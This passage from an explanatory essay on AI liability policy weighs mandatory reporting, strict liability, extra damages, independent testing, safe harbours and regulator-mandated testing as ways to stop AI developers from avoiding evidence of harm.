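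Mandatory reporting reduces the problem where it applies, because a company can't lawfully keep quiet about an incident. But it can discourage investigation if the duty begins only when the company learns of the harm. The EU's code of practice deals with this by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers little reason to investigate household advice.

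Ramakrishnan thinks that replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove developers' incentive to avoid creating evidence. Evidence of wrongdoing could still increase the damages, and a developer would still gain by making causation hard to prove. For example, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it instead releases the weights for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

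### Remedies and what they would cost

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example above, suppose the one successful victim received four times the ordinary award. Failing to investigate would then cost the developer $2 million, more than investigating would. But the penalty applies only if a victim wins, and a cautious company might send regulators many trivial reports to protect itself.

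Another of his proposals would impose extra damages on a developer that had not hired competent, independent testers. Outsiders may try inputs that the company's own staff would not think of, and they have less reason to ignore an embarrassing result. Their work costs money, which would burden small developers most. Testers also need access to models, and they may avoid criticising a company that can withdraw it. To help with strange inputs, the law would also have to specify what the testers cover, since an outside team that tested only for bioweapons and cyberattacks would miss the cleaning advice.

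For catastrophic harm, he also suggests penalizing developers for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if the omission may have caused the harm. Directors and officers could have to pay these penalties personally. The penalties would spread good safeguards quickly but could also push companies to copy expensive measures that don't work.

A safe harbour would do the opposite and reward testing. For example, a developer that passed an approved set of tests could be presumed to have taken reasonable care. That would give companies a clear target and make insurance easier to price. But standard tests omit strange inputs almost by definition, so the safe harbour would protect developers against many of the claims in which careful testing matters most. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting plaintiffs rebut the presumption with evidence of a known weakness that the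 tests did not cover.

A narrower safe harbour would protect the records without changing liability. American law already does this for some road-safety data. States survey dangerous roads to obtain federal money for repairs, and plaintiffs suing over an accident can't use the information compiled for that purpose. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). If the same rule covered AI test results, developers would have less reason to fear testing for failures, but the user with asthma might lose the best evidence in the case. A compromise would let plaintiffs use the results to prove negligence, but not to seek punitive damages if the developer had reported the weakness and repaired it promptly.

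Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts with legal power to check that developers are investigating risks before anyone gets hurt. Rane also wants regulators to require testing and publication of the results, so that courts have them when they decide what was foreseeable. Published results would help victims who cannot afford their own experts. But the regulator would need skilled staff, access to models and the time to examine frequent releases, and whoever set its priorities would have to decide how much of that time to spend on ordinary injuries.
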